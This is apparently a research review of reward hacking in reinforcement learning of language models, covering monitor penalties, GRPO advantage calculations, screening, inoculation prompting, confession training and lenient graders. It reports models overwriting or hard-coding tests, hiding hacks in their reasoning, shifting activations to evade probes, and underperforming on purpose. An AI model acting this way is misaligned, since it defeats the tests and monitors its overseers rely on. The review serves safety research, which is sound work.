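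The outcome at a penalty weight of 1 depended on the monitor and the length of training. The researchers compared their monitor with a self-report probe, which appends a question about honesty and reads the model's internal state as it answers "Yes". At 120 updates the two gave similar results, with wide variation between seeds. Between updates 260 and 360, cheating had disappeared under the researchers' monitor but still made up 50.9% of passing solutions under the self-report probe. At a weight of 0.5, the self-report probe did better (52.5% against 81.3% at 120 updates). A penalty close to the boundary is therefore an unreliable deterrent, because its effect can depend on the monitor.

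Severe penalties might also discourage honest work, because the penalty weight multiplies false suspicions too. In this experiment the effect was small. Late in training on correct tests, at a weight of 10, an honest passing solution lost an average of only 0.05 of its reward under the first monitor. Under the self-report probe it lost 1.99, twice the reward for passing, yet honest passes were only slightly rarer (26.7% of attempts against 28.7%). False suspicion matters less when it affects most honest answers equally, because a deduction shared by a whole group cancels out.

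### When honest work pays better

A penalty doesn't always need to make cheating score lower than honest failure. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task around a number puzzle in which the model must combine several given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives two files, one for its answer and one containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target to something it can reach or rewriting the test so that every answer passes. Correct answers are easy to verify, so the researchers always know whether a passing solution is genuine.

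Most of the eight models did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The results changed when the models first learned to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated on puzzles it could not solve. Its cheats made up 1.2% of the examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, cheated on more than 96% of puzzles in the final test after imitating these examples and then going through reinforcement learning.

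The researchers used this model to test penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A genuine solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a hack earned 1 minus the penalty. Every hack was penalized. Detection is easy here because cheating requires editing something other than the answer, which a simple comparison of files reveals. A hack still earned more than an honest failure under all three penalties, but each penalty brought hacking below 20%. Larger penalties worked better. The share of puzzles that the model genuinely solved recovered and kept rising.

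Khalifa and colleagues do not explain why a hack that still earns reward should become less common, but the advantage formula suggests a reason. Suppose a share q of the honest rollouts in a group solve the puzzle. A hack scores above the group average if 1 − p is greater than q, and below it if 1 − p is less than q. With p = 0.5, training encourages hacks on puzzles that honest attempts solve less than half the time and discourages them on puzzles that honest attempts solve more often. The thresholds for the other two penalties are 75% (p = 0.25) and 25% (p = 0.75). Without a penalty, the threshold is 100%, so a hack never scores below average.

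If one rollout in a group of eight hacks and earns 0.5, two solve the puzzle, and five fail, the average reward is 0.31 and the hack gets an advantage of +0.44. The two solutions each get +1.60, so training promotes solving much more strongly than hacking. If five rollouts later solve the puzzle and two fail, the average rises to 0.69 and the same hack, still worth 0.5, gets −0.44. The penalty hasn't changed, but hacking now earns less than average because the policy has become better at the puzzle.

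A light penalty works only if the model can become good enough at solving the puzzles without cheating. When the researchers removed all cheating from the examples that the model imitated, it eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles, so even the 75% threshold was within reach. Some puzzles are presumably too hard for the model to reach that threshold, and on those, training with a light penalty would still reward cheating.

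How often honest attempts succeed also explains why similar penalties had opposite effects in two experiments. A hack on the number puzzle keeps half its reward when p = 0.5. A detected shortcut in *HACKTRACE* keeps about half at a weight of 0.5, but the penalty achieved nothing there. Honest passes in that experiment never rose much above 30% of attempts, even under the best penalties, and they could not occur at all on the impossible training problems. Honest attempts therefore scored too low on average to make a shortcut with half its reward unattractive.

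Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems directly. They made a medium and an easy training set of the same size as the original. The untrained model's accuracy was 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set, compared with 20% on the original. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easy set hacked, compared with all runs on the original, and hacking began about 70 updates later on average. The easier sets also reduced hacking in runs with penalties. To check whether the easy set had only delayed hacking, the researchers extended its unmonitored runs from 400 to 800 updates and found almost no further change.

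An overwrite on the easy set still earned full reward, so the inequality alone would predict that overwriting spreads. But when most solutions in a group are honest, a hack earns no more than they do, and its advantage shrinks towards zero. Training then does little to reinforce the hack over solving the problem. The authors suggest that frequent rewards for correct answers keep the policy from drifting towards the hack.

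### Large penalties for rare accidents

Penalties can also fail when they are severe. The agents in the experiments by Dong and colleagues carry out routine office and computing requests, such as deleting a set of files, and can give up a little reward to check for hidden hazards, such as another system that depends on one of the files. The researchers wrote 1,295 of these tasks, called SafeTask. Hazards occur in 12.4% of episodes on average, and the median task's rate is 8%. The researchers kept a task only if acting directly earned between 0.03 and 0.30 more on average than the best safe approach, so ordinary training favored skipping the check.

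They trained three models and recorded how often an episode with a hazard ended in harm.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Untrained, with a cautious prompt | 85.5% | 80.0% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalties multiplied by 4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, penalties multiplied by 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
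| GRPO with a limit on harm | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Ordinary GRPO training made all three models more harmful. Multiplying the penalties by 8 helped slightly, but the models remained more harmful than before training. Where harm declined, the agents were not checking more often.

A rough calculation suggests that these penalties were large enough to make checking first the better choice on average. The median penalty for a catastrophe is 0.70. If a hazard is present 8% of the time and acting directly always triggers it, multiplying the penalty by 8 lowers the average reward for acting directly by a further 7 × 0.70 × 0.08, or about 0.39. This is more than 0.30, the largest advantage that acting directly had on any task, so a learner that maximized average reward would now check first on such a task.

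GRPO standardizes scores within each group of rollouts, which changes the comparison between checking and acting directly. If one agent checks and 31 act directly in a group of 32, the size used here, then at a hazard rate of 8%, about 7.5% of such groups contain no accident. In these groups, only the careful agent has a lower score, so it gets an advantage of −5.57 even if checking lowered its score only slightly. In the other groups, a very large penalty makes the accidents stand out, and the careful agent shares a small positive advantage, about +0.29 on average, with the agents that acted directly without an accident. Across all groups, checking gets an average advantage of −0.15, which no increase in the penalty can make positive.

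The calculation is a simplification, since real rollouts also differ in ways unrelated to checking. The sign also depends on the hazard rate. Above roughly 9%, a large enough penalty would favour checking in this example, so larger penalties should help on some tasks in the collection. That may be one reason multiplying by 8 helped a little.

With the original penalties, the risk-averse method TAP reduced harm below the untrained level in all three models, and by a wide margin in two. Agents trained with it still completed at least 94% of tasks in episodes without a hazard. But most hazards led to harm, including two thirds of those in Qwen3-8B's episodes. The figure for Qwen3-8B is an average over three seeds, and the others come from single runs.

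The cautious prompt is a baseline with no penalty, only an instruction to the untrained model to check that an action is safe before changing or deleting data. It reduced harm by 5 to 8 percentage points, even though the requests to two of the models ended by asking for as few tool calls as possible. For OLMo-3-7B, the prompt did slightly better than TAP (80.0% against 81.6%), although the paper describes it as the weaker remedy throughout. On a second benchmark, of unauthorized actions, the prompt slightly increased harm in all three models, so its benefit was not reliable. Qwen3-8B's harm rate on that benchmark started at 31.2% and rose to 86.3% under GRPO, while TAP eliminated harm. The benchmark covered only four types of task.

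### Why similar penalties had different effects

The experiments differ in three ways that matter for the result. In the table below, acting without a check counts as the violation in the hazard tasks, and the accident takes the place of the inspector.

| Experiment | How often a violation brings the penalty | Penalized violation compared with honest failure | Success of honest attempts | Result |
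|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, p from 0.25 to 0.75 | always | better | up to about 78% | hacking below 20% |
| Printed answers, weight 0.5 | nearly always | better | low, and zero on some problems | no effect |
| Printed answers, weight 2 or 10 | nearly always | worse | about 30% | cheating 2–5% of passes |
| Overwritten tests, half-size penalty | about half the time | better | 20–35% | no effect |
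| Overwritten tests, double penalty | about half the time | worse | 20–35% | fewer runs hack |
| Hidden hazards, penalties × 8 | about one time in eight | worse | checking usually works but costs reward | 94–96% of hazards cause harm |

When nearly every violation is detected, a modest penalty works if honest attempts often succeed. If they rarely succeed, the penalty must make cheating worse than failing. When detection is rare, penalties of these sizes are not enough, because most violations still earn more reward than compliance, and each of those violations strengthens the habit. A harsher penalty can make up for rare detection only up to a point, which depends on how training converts rewards into updates.

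The evidence that standardization limits the effect of severity is less direct than the rest. All four teams used GRPO, and at least three divided rewards by the spread within each group of samples. None repeated the same penalties without the division, so nobody has shown experimentally how much severity would matter without it. The claim rests on the algebra and on how well it fits two results, the small difference between weights of 2 and 10 in *HACKTRACE* and the weak effect of multiplying penalties by 8. Dong and colleagues did remove the standardization from TAP, and the method then worked less well (71.9% harm for Qwen3-8B and 99.6% for Gemma-3-4B). But this change affects how strongly TAP reacts to bad outcomes and doesn't test how GRPO reacts to a larger penalty.

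### Other tasks, larger models and unknown violations

A penalty on one form of cheating can reduce another. Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two programming benchmarks not used in its reinforcement learning. They showed the model up to three tests for each problem and used another model to judge whether each passing solution had copied its answers from those tests. After training on the number puzzles without a penalty, 38% of passing solutions on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, were cheats. The rate fell to 15% as the penalty rose. On the harder LeetCodeDataset, it fell from 14% to 3%.

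The model had learned to rewrite the test in the puzzles, but it cheated on these benchmarks by hard-coding answers, so something more general than a specific exploit had carried over. A simpler explanation than an expectation of punishment is that unpenalized training reinforced cheating in general and the penalties reduced how much the model practised it. Even with the strongest penalty, the cheating rate on HumanEval remained well above the original model's, which was only 3% of passing solutions before this training. The rate also depends on honest skill, because solving more problems properly lowers the share of passing solutions that are cheats.

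All of these policies are small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. *HACKTRACE* applied a penalty weight of 10 to the largest, Qwen3-14B, and cheating fell from 95.9% of passing solutions to 4.0%, much as it had in the smaller model. This is some evidence that the effect does not disappear in larger models, although frontier models are far more capable and might find exploits that a monitor has never encountered. Susceptibility also varies between models of similar size. In the puzzle experiment, Llama-3.1-8B imitated the same contaminated examples as the others but never began to cheat.

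The researchers also knew what the violation was before they chose a penalty, because they had planted the loophole, permitted the shortcut or designed the hazard. They could measure exactly how often it occurred. A developer who doesn't know which exploits a policy will discover can't estimate how often they will be detected, and so can't work out how large the penalty has to be. The language model that monitored the LeetCode runs came closest to this situation, since its instructions described reward hacking in general terms without mentioning the overwrite. It caught 67% of overwrites at first, but in the runs that Wong and colleagues examined, its accuracy dropped by 43% during training, so a penalty that was just large enough at the beginning would have been too small by the end.

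## Training experiments in which violations are flagged but not penalized

A developer who can detect or anticipate a violation can respond without lowering its score, by dropping the example, stating a rule in the prompt, rewording the instruction to permit the violation, or having the model report on itself. Several of these responses give the model text to read, which the penalty experiments never did, so they offer the first chance to look for an effect of words apart from reward.

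### Dropping the violations

In their LeetCode task, Wong and colleagues screened responses with the true labels instead of a fallible monitor, which removed every hack from the update and kept every other response. Hacking still took over in four of ten runs, compared with all ten without any intervention. Four is a surprising number given that the screening made no mistakes.

This happened because a response counted as a hack only if it overwrote `run_tests()` and lacked a correct solution. Training therefore kept overwrites that failed to pass, as well as correct solutions that also overwrote the tests. The latter earned full reward. In a run that the researchers examined closely, these two kinds of response came to make up most of those left after screening.

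Suppose that in a group of 16 responses, four solve the problem and also overwrite the tests, four only overwrite the tests, and eight fail honestly. Screening removes the four hacks. Among the remaining 12, each solution gets an advantage of +1.41 and each honest failure gets −0.71, so training promotes only responses that contain an overwrite and discourages only responses that don't. On a problem the policy can't solve, the habit of overwriting then produces a full hack. Screening removes that hack too, so the update doesn't discourage it. Penalizing the four hacks by 3.0 instead of removing them would give each an advantage of −0.58. This would put some pressure against overwriting, but the four solutions, at +1.73 each, would outweigh it. A penalty of 6.0 would make the two pressures equal.

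Screening with real monitors had mixed results, and with a language model as the monitor it brought no benefit. With a probe, it kept the policy from learning to shift its internal activations to avoid detection, as it had under penalties, but some runs still found hacks that the probe misclassified from the start. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend combining screening with a very sensitive threshold, so that it also catches attempts. In their medical task, they set the probe to catch 75% of sycophantic answers, at which level it wrongly flagged 48% of the others. Together with easier questions, this cut sycophancy by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered accuracy by about one point. A probe used as a penalty at a stricter threshold had brought no benefit. In a third task, writing biographies, screening did slightly worse than a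 penalty.

Khalifa and colleagues screened for cheating earlier, before reinforcement learning began. Their number-puzzle model had learned to cheat by imitating another model's solutions. When they deleted the cheats from those examples and ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero throughout, even though it still earned reward. Reinforcement can only strengthen what a policy sometimes does, and the model trained on the cleaned examples almost never tampered with the files. In the LeetCode task, the policy discovered the overwrite by itself during training, and screening left in place a version of it that still earned reward.

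An advantage of filtering the examples is that each one needs an exact check only once, before training starts. But the model in this test had not cheated under reinforcement learning alone, so filtering only restored its original behaviour. Two of the eight models in the study, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat without seeing any examples. Filtering also protects less well if it misses some cheats. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. In all three models, cheating rose most slowly at 5%. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19% with 5% cheats, compared with roughly half at the higher proportions, but in Llama-3.2-3B it reached about 80% at every proportion.

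### Rules that the reward contradicts

Khalifa and colleagues gave their cheating-prone model advance warnings during reinforcement learning by adding one of two rules to its prompts. The milder rule was to leave the test file alone and use legitimate arithmetic. The stricter one listed forbidden tricks and included the line "Any such attempts will invalidate your solution." This was untrue, because tampering still earned full reward. Even so, both rules brought hacking below 20%, and they worked faster than penalties.

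The share of puzzles the model solved without cheating fell to zero under the strict rule and settled near 40% under the mild one, compared with 78% after filtering. The paper does not explain the collapse. One possible explanation is that the rule suppresses cheating before the model can solve many puzzles. Most GRPO groups then contain only failures, so every advantage in those groups is zero and training has nothing to reinforce. The result also shows how an empty threat can work. A policy can learn that a threat is empty only by breaking the rule and collecting the reward, so a policy that stops trying to break the rule never learns this.

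*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which ignoring a warning against hacking carried no penalty. The researchers trained four open-weight models on hard programming-contest problems. The prompt always described three ways to fool the test program, such as ending the process with a success code before any test could fail. It came in five versions, which differed only in what was added: a request to hack, a statement that passing was all that mattered, nothing, an instruction not to hack, or a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack. Under all five, training rewarded any response that passed.

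Over 500 updates, hacking came to dominate under every version, though the two prohibitions delayed and modestly reduced it. A stricter evaluator, which the researchers kept out of the reward, found almost no genuine solutions. The chance of honest success, q in the break-even inequality, was therefore close to zero, and breaking the unpenalized rule was almost the only way to earn reward. The puzzle model, by contrast, had a real alternative to breaking the rule. Hu's prohibitions also came with a description of the exploits, which gave the policy specific violations to try.

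In some models, the prohibitions changed the written reasoning more than they changed the hacking. Another language model classified the reasoning before each confirmed hack by whether it acknowledged the trick, left it out, or presented it as legitimate. The table gives the share of hacks that the reasoning acknowledged.

| Addition to the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
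|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98.7% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 99.3% |
| Only passing matters | 98.6% | 99.0% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| None | 97.7% | 2.0% | 20.3% | 100.0% |
| Do not hack | 0.0% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 88.6% |
| Hacking is misaligned | 1.7% | 1.0% | 59.3% | 89.9% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B shows the clearest effect of a prohibition. The larger Qwen model mostly hid its hacks even under the neutral prompt, and Gemma mostly acknowledged them under every prompt. Hu and colleagues questioned the 7B model further, both before training and after training under the harshest prompt, whose rule the reward contradicted. Both times, it correctly identified the tricks as reward hacks when given multiple-choice questions. But when asked about its own use of a trick, it sometimes described the trick as a way to *prevent* reward hacking, and training made such answers more common.

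A developer can also train a model to follow the rules first. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, here a short document with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules. In one experiment, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalized it for answering the same requests written in plain words.

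The original model gave harmful answers to 8% of new requests in the maths format before this training and to 82% after 60 updates. The models with the constitution had reached 60% by then, and by 120 updates they nearly matched the original model. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm changed just as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule. Continuing to reward the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65%.

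The models' reasoning differed more than their behaviour. The models with the constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. In one case, a model generated reasoning that a shiv was "just a small weapon". These arguments concern the scope of a rule, and a model can learn to produce them without learning whether the rule is enforced. Khursheed and colleagues also tried putting the constitution back into the prompt and starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the harmfulness rate close to its earlier level.

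A second experiment rewarded hacking in coding environments. On programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution learned to hack too. But the models with the constitution still hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks with a stated, exploitable grading rule, such as counting grateful phrases in a thank-you note, so unpunished violations in coding had not erased all of the earlier training.

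### Asking for the violation

Inoculation prompting resolves the conflict between rule and reward by changing the rule, so that the prompt requests the violation during training. This is attractive because it needs no monitor, whereas a penalty fails when the detection rate is too low. The developer only has to be able to describe the violation in advance.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in supervised training, where the model imitates fixed responses. In the coding setting, they trained Qwen-2-7B on answers that all hard-coded the result of the one test shown in the prompt. They added an instruction to write code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs, then removed the instruction for evaluation. With two of the four wordings of the instruction, the model produced more correct solutions than it had before training. Presumably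 it learned the format and syntax of the answers but associated the hard-coding with the instruction. When half the examples were honest, all four wordings led to more correct solutions than before training.

The other three settings produced similar results:

- Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive. An instruction to rate such reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy that the false pattern had cost.
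- Gemma 2B learned to solve arithmetic problems from examples in which the user was always right. Most instructions stating that the user was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers.
- Qwen-2-7B imitated persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit. Four of five instructions to be unpleasant made its later replies less abusive than a request for good behaviour at test time did.

A short calculation suggests why the method works. In supervised training, the push towards the next token in an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises a cheating token's probability from 0.01 under the ordinary prompt to 0.9, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The model then learns little from the example, and much of what it does learn depends on the instruction being present. If this explanation is right, instructions that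 already elicit the violation before training should protect best. Wichers and colleagues found such a correlation in four of five cases, ranging from 0.57 to 0.90. They did not find it in the fifth because none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model cheat.

The method is sensitive to wording. In the arithmetic setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Unrelated instructions, such as one to answer in English, gave little protection, which suggests that meaning matters. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the benefit to the model associating the behaviour with any fixed prompt that is present throughout training and absent afterwards. It also cites a finding that sentences built like an inoculation prompt can trigger misbehaviour even when they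 mean the opposite. If that holds widely, a warning that resembles the original permission could trigger the violation it forbids.

In reinforcement learning, the instruction also changes what the policy does during training. When Khalifa and colleagues told two models about the loophole in the number puzzle, both cheated on nearly every puzzle in training but almost never after the instruction was removed. In the one model they tracked for genuine solutions, these dropped early and only partly recovered, perhaps because a policy that cheats gets little practice at solving puzzles. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes the protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as partial. Anthropic nevertheless uses the technique to train its Claude models.

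*Recontextualization*, a method that Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates the two effects. The model first answers under a prompt that discourages the violation, so it cheats less often. Training then treats the answer as a response to a prompt that permits cheating. The model learns to associate any remaining cheating with permission, while its honest answers teach it to behave well even when cheating is permitted. Wichers and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for reinforcement learning that uses an ordinary prompt in the first step.

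*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels each training prompt with the kind of evaluation that will apply. This is meant to teach the model how its behaviour should vary with the quality of oversight, so that a label for stricter evaluation later produces better behaviour. The paper reports only two small proof-of-concept experiments. The method resembles a beneficial use of the expectation claim, since the model would learn to link a message about oversight with the standard that follows.

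### Teaching approval in advance

An inoculation prompt works only while the developer controls the prompts. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether a model could learn the same message beforehand by training on documents. They were concerned with *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations.

Researchers rewarded Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for passing incorrect tests on 103 programming problems. The models that learned to hack did so almost every time, with or without an inoculation prompt that permitted it. The researchers then scored each model on ten measures of wider misbehaviour, including whether it would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Hacking came with a clear rise in misalignment when there was no prompt, but models given the prompt scored close to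 those that had never learned to hack.

For the alternative, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably. After the same reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them.

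Documents did affect later learning in a control experiment, where about 19,000 of them described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents that then learned to hack were more likely to judge actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model has absorbed from ordinary text. They tested one model in one environment, and larger or better-targeted collections of documents might have a larger effect. The benefit of inoculation itself is also less settled than their result suggests, since they cite another team that found no measurable improvement in the models it tested.

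A model can express a belief about violations, maintain it when challenged and still generalize from training as if it lacked that belief. Given this result, a model's answer when asked whether it expects warnings to have consequences would be weak evidence of what empty warnings had taught it.

### Training on the criticism itself

When the text of a warning becomes training data, as in the method of Luo and colleagues, a soft correction changes the model's weights without any penalty. The violation stays in the data, but the criticism keeps the model from associating it with praise, which developers later use to prompt the model.

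How well this works depends on the detection rate. Suppose 20% of responses cheat, 90% of the cheats are criticised, and all other responses receive praise. Praised cheats then make up 2% of all responses, and 82% of all responses receive praise, so a model that imitates its data perfectly will cheat about 2.4% of the time when conditioned on praise. If only 10% of the cheats are criticised, the figure is about 18%. The severity of the criticism doesn't matter, because a mild comment separates the examples as well as a harsh one, provided the model can distinguish it from praise.

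The method has the same structure as inoculation prompting, except that a criticism replaces the permission, and developers later withhold the criticism. A user's complaint could still trigger the bad response, so a model trained this way may need separate training to treat criticism as a reason to stop.

### Rewarding the admission

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that doesn't penalize the model for violations it admits. The model gives its answer and then, on request, writes a report listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and keep what it gained from the violation.

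The reward for confessing applies only to the text of the confession. It adds nothing to the advantage of the answer, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the incentive to break rules. Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming problem that a model could solve honestly 10% of the time and fake successfully 50% of the time. Faking maximizes the expected reward for the answer. In the confession, the model could again try to fool the judge with a 50% chance of success, but an honest account of the trick is easy to write and check. If the judge accepts that account more than half the time, honesty gives the confession a higher expected reward.

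OpenAI trained a model on tasks such as writing a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. A weak judge that counted words badly graded the answers, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. Its accuracy according to the judge rose, while its true accuracy fell. Meanwhile, the model's confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, until it admitted almost all of its failures.

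The faulty reward is enough to explain the rise in misbehaviour. Finding out whether the amnesty contributed would require a comparison run with the same judge and no confessions. The experiment does show that a model can learn to identify and report violations without committing fewer of them. OpenAI likewise says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

Confessions work well as a source of information. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour in a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. Most of the failures to confess came from genuine confusion. In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that training improved reports mainly when the model had misbehaved. It more often named the violation as a failure and less often said it was unsure. A test of deliberate underperformance appeared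 to be an exception, because the model would admit to wrong answers without saying that it gave them to avoid a threshold.

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that this could in principle affect task performance. The paper also describes a related method in which models learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and then admitted to hidden goals in quite different tests. Models can evidently carry a habit of reporting into new situations, even when they have not also learned to comply.

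### Reward history and expected consequences

The screening results show only the effects of reinforcement, because the policy never read a warning. Screening removed hacks, but a rewarded habit survived and caused hacking to return. The confession experiments also don't test how a policy reacts to someone else's warning. They measure how it reports its own violations after it has answered.

The contradicted rules come closer to the expectation claim, because the policy was rewarded for breaking a prohibition it had read. But Hu's policies saw the same prohibition throughout training, so reward for hacking under that exact text can explain their behavior. The failed reminders in the constitution experiment are more suggestive, since those models had broken rules they had previously learned to follow. A simpler explanation may be that training had strongly reinforced harmful answers in the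 maths format, and a reminder was too weak to outweigh that. Giving the original model the same training and then the same reminder would separate the two explanations. If it responded to the reminder more than the models with the constitution did, that would mean their history of breaking rules had made the rules less effective.

Inoculation prompting provides the best reason to take the expectation claim seriously. In the supervised experiments, models trained on identical responses behaved differently afterwards when the accompanying words differed. Words that carry no reward can therefore affect how a model behaves in new situations. However, those words granted permission, which is a different message from an ignored warning. The same design could test the expectation claim by training one copy of a model to imitate violations that follow a warning and another to imitate the same violations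 without the warning. Because the responses are fixed, neither copy could cheat more than the other during training, which removes the main difficulty of running this comparison with reinforcement learning.

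## Experiments with lenient and sycophantic graders

A grader can criticise an answer and still give it a high score. Ordinary training passes only the score to the policy, so the correction is unintentionally soft. In experiments with such graders, any effect on the policy's behaviour therefore comes through the reward.

### Paying for a fault the grader noticed

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to mark 224 exam solutions by high-school students. Each model had to go through the steps and identify the correct and incorrect reasoning before giving a score. When a second human marked a sample of 50 solutions, the two human scores were identical for 82% of them. No model matched the human score on more than 38% of solutions.

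The researchers examined 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how serious an error was. After a calculation error, the model often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there, while the human markers applied the rubric strictly. In another 20, it was too forgiving of gaps in the logic. In two of the paper's worked examples, the judge identified the key error and still gave too many marks.

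Graders of code can be generous for a different reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on automated prompt improvement, describes judges that overrated tidy naming and clear comments and gave too little weight to defects that matter only when the program runs. In one early prototype, an optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. This constant score was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's usual fours and fives, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96.

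*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines models that rate how relevant a passage is to a search. The models seldom gave an irrelevant passage the top rating, but they frequently rated it marginally or moderately relevant. Under GRPO, a middling score can still reinforce a flawed answer, because the answer gets a positive advantage if most of its group scored lower.

### Leniency compared with random error

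Generosity is harmless in one simple case. A grader that adds a point to every answer also adds a point to the group average, so every advantage stays the same. Random mistakes do more damage, but less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the standard calculation for a grader that passes or fails each answer. Suppose it wrongly passes a share a of incorrect answers and wrongly fails a share b of correct ones, at random. An incorrect answer then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b, so the difference between them is

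1 − a − b

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Learning slows down, but correct answers still earn more.

Experiments broadly agree that models can tolerate some grading errors, within limits. In one study in the survey, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising the share of wrong answers randomly marked correct from 5% to 50% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878, though with a single random seed. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

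Suppose instead that the grader makes the same number of mistakes, but makes them whenever an incorrect answer opens with a certain phrase. At first 30% of incorrect answers contain the phrase, so a is again 0.3. But an incorrect answer receives a reward of 1 with the phrase and 0 without it, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every incorrect answer contains it, a is 1 and incorrect answers receive at least as much reward as correct ones. This outcome can't be predicted from the error rate measured before training.

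Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test of lenient grading on arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues. When the grader accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. When the accepted phrase was the opener "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a phrase that worked only half the time, because the phrase's advantage over an ordinary answer was too small. Policies also find such weaknesses in real judges. In another study, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to approve.

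How soon a model learns to exploit a grader's bias depends partly on whether the favoured feature already tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. On instruction-following tasks, a bonus for particular words led to hacking after about 116 updates. A bonus for self-praise took about 478, because answers containing self-praise tended to be worse and training initially discouraged it. The self-praise bonus still hurt performance on a health benchmark, where the model trained with it scored 36.1, below both the untrained model (42.8) and one trained without the bonus (47.4). In two of the eight combinations of task and bias, no hacking appeared.

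### How common leniency is

In the largest comparison, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 recordings of agents working on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people independently judged whether each agent had completed its task, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Twenty-seven models then judged the same recordings.

Judges wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. Among the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Two thirds of all errors were incomplete tasks accepted as successes. Sun and colleagues report that this was every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. But their accuracy figures show at least one exception. The strictest of the 27 judges rejected 27% of the successful runs and accepted only 8% of the failed ones, so most of its mistakes were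 wrong rejections. The claim may hold only for the seven representative judges in the paper's detailed breakdown.

The judges were more lenient on difficult cases. The researchers collected 284 such recordings, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. The most accurate judge accepted 30% of the failed runs in this set, and the weakest accepted more than 98%.

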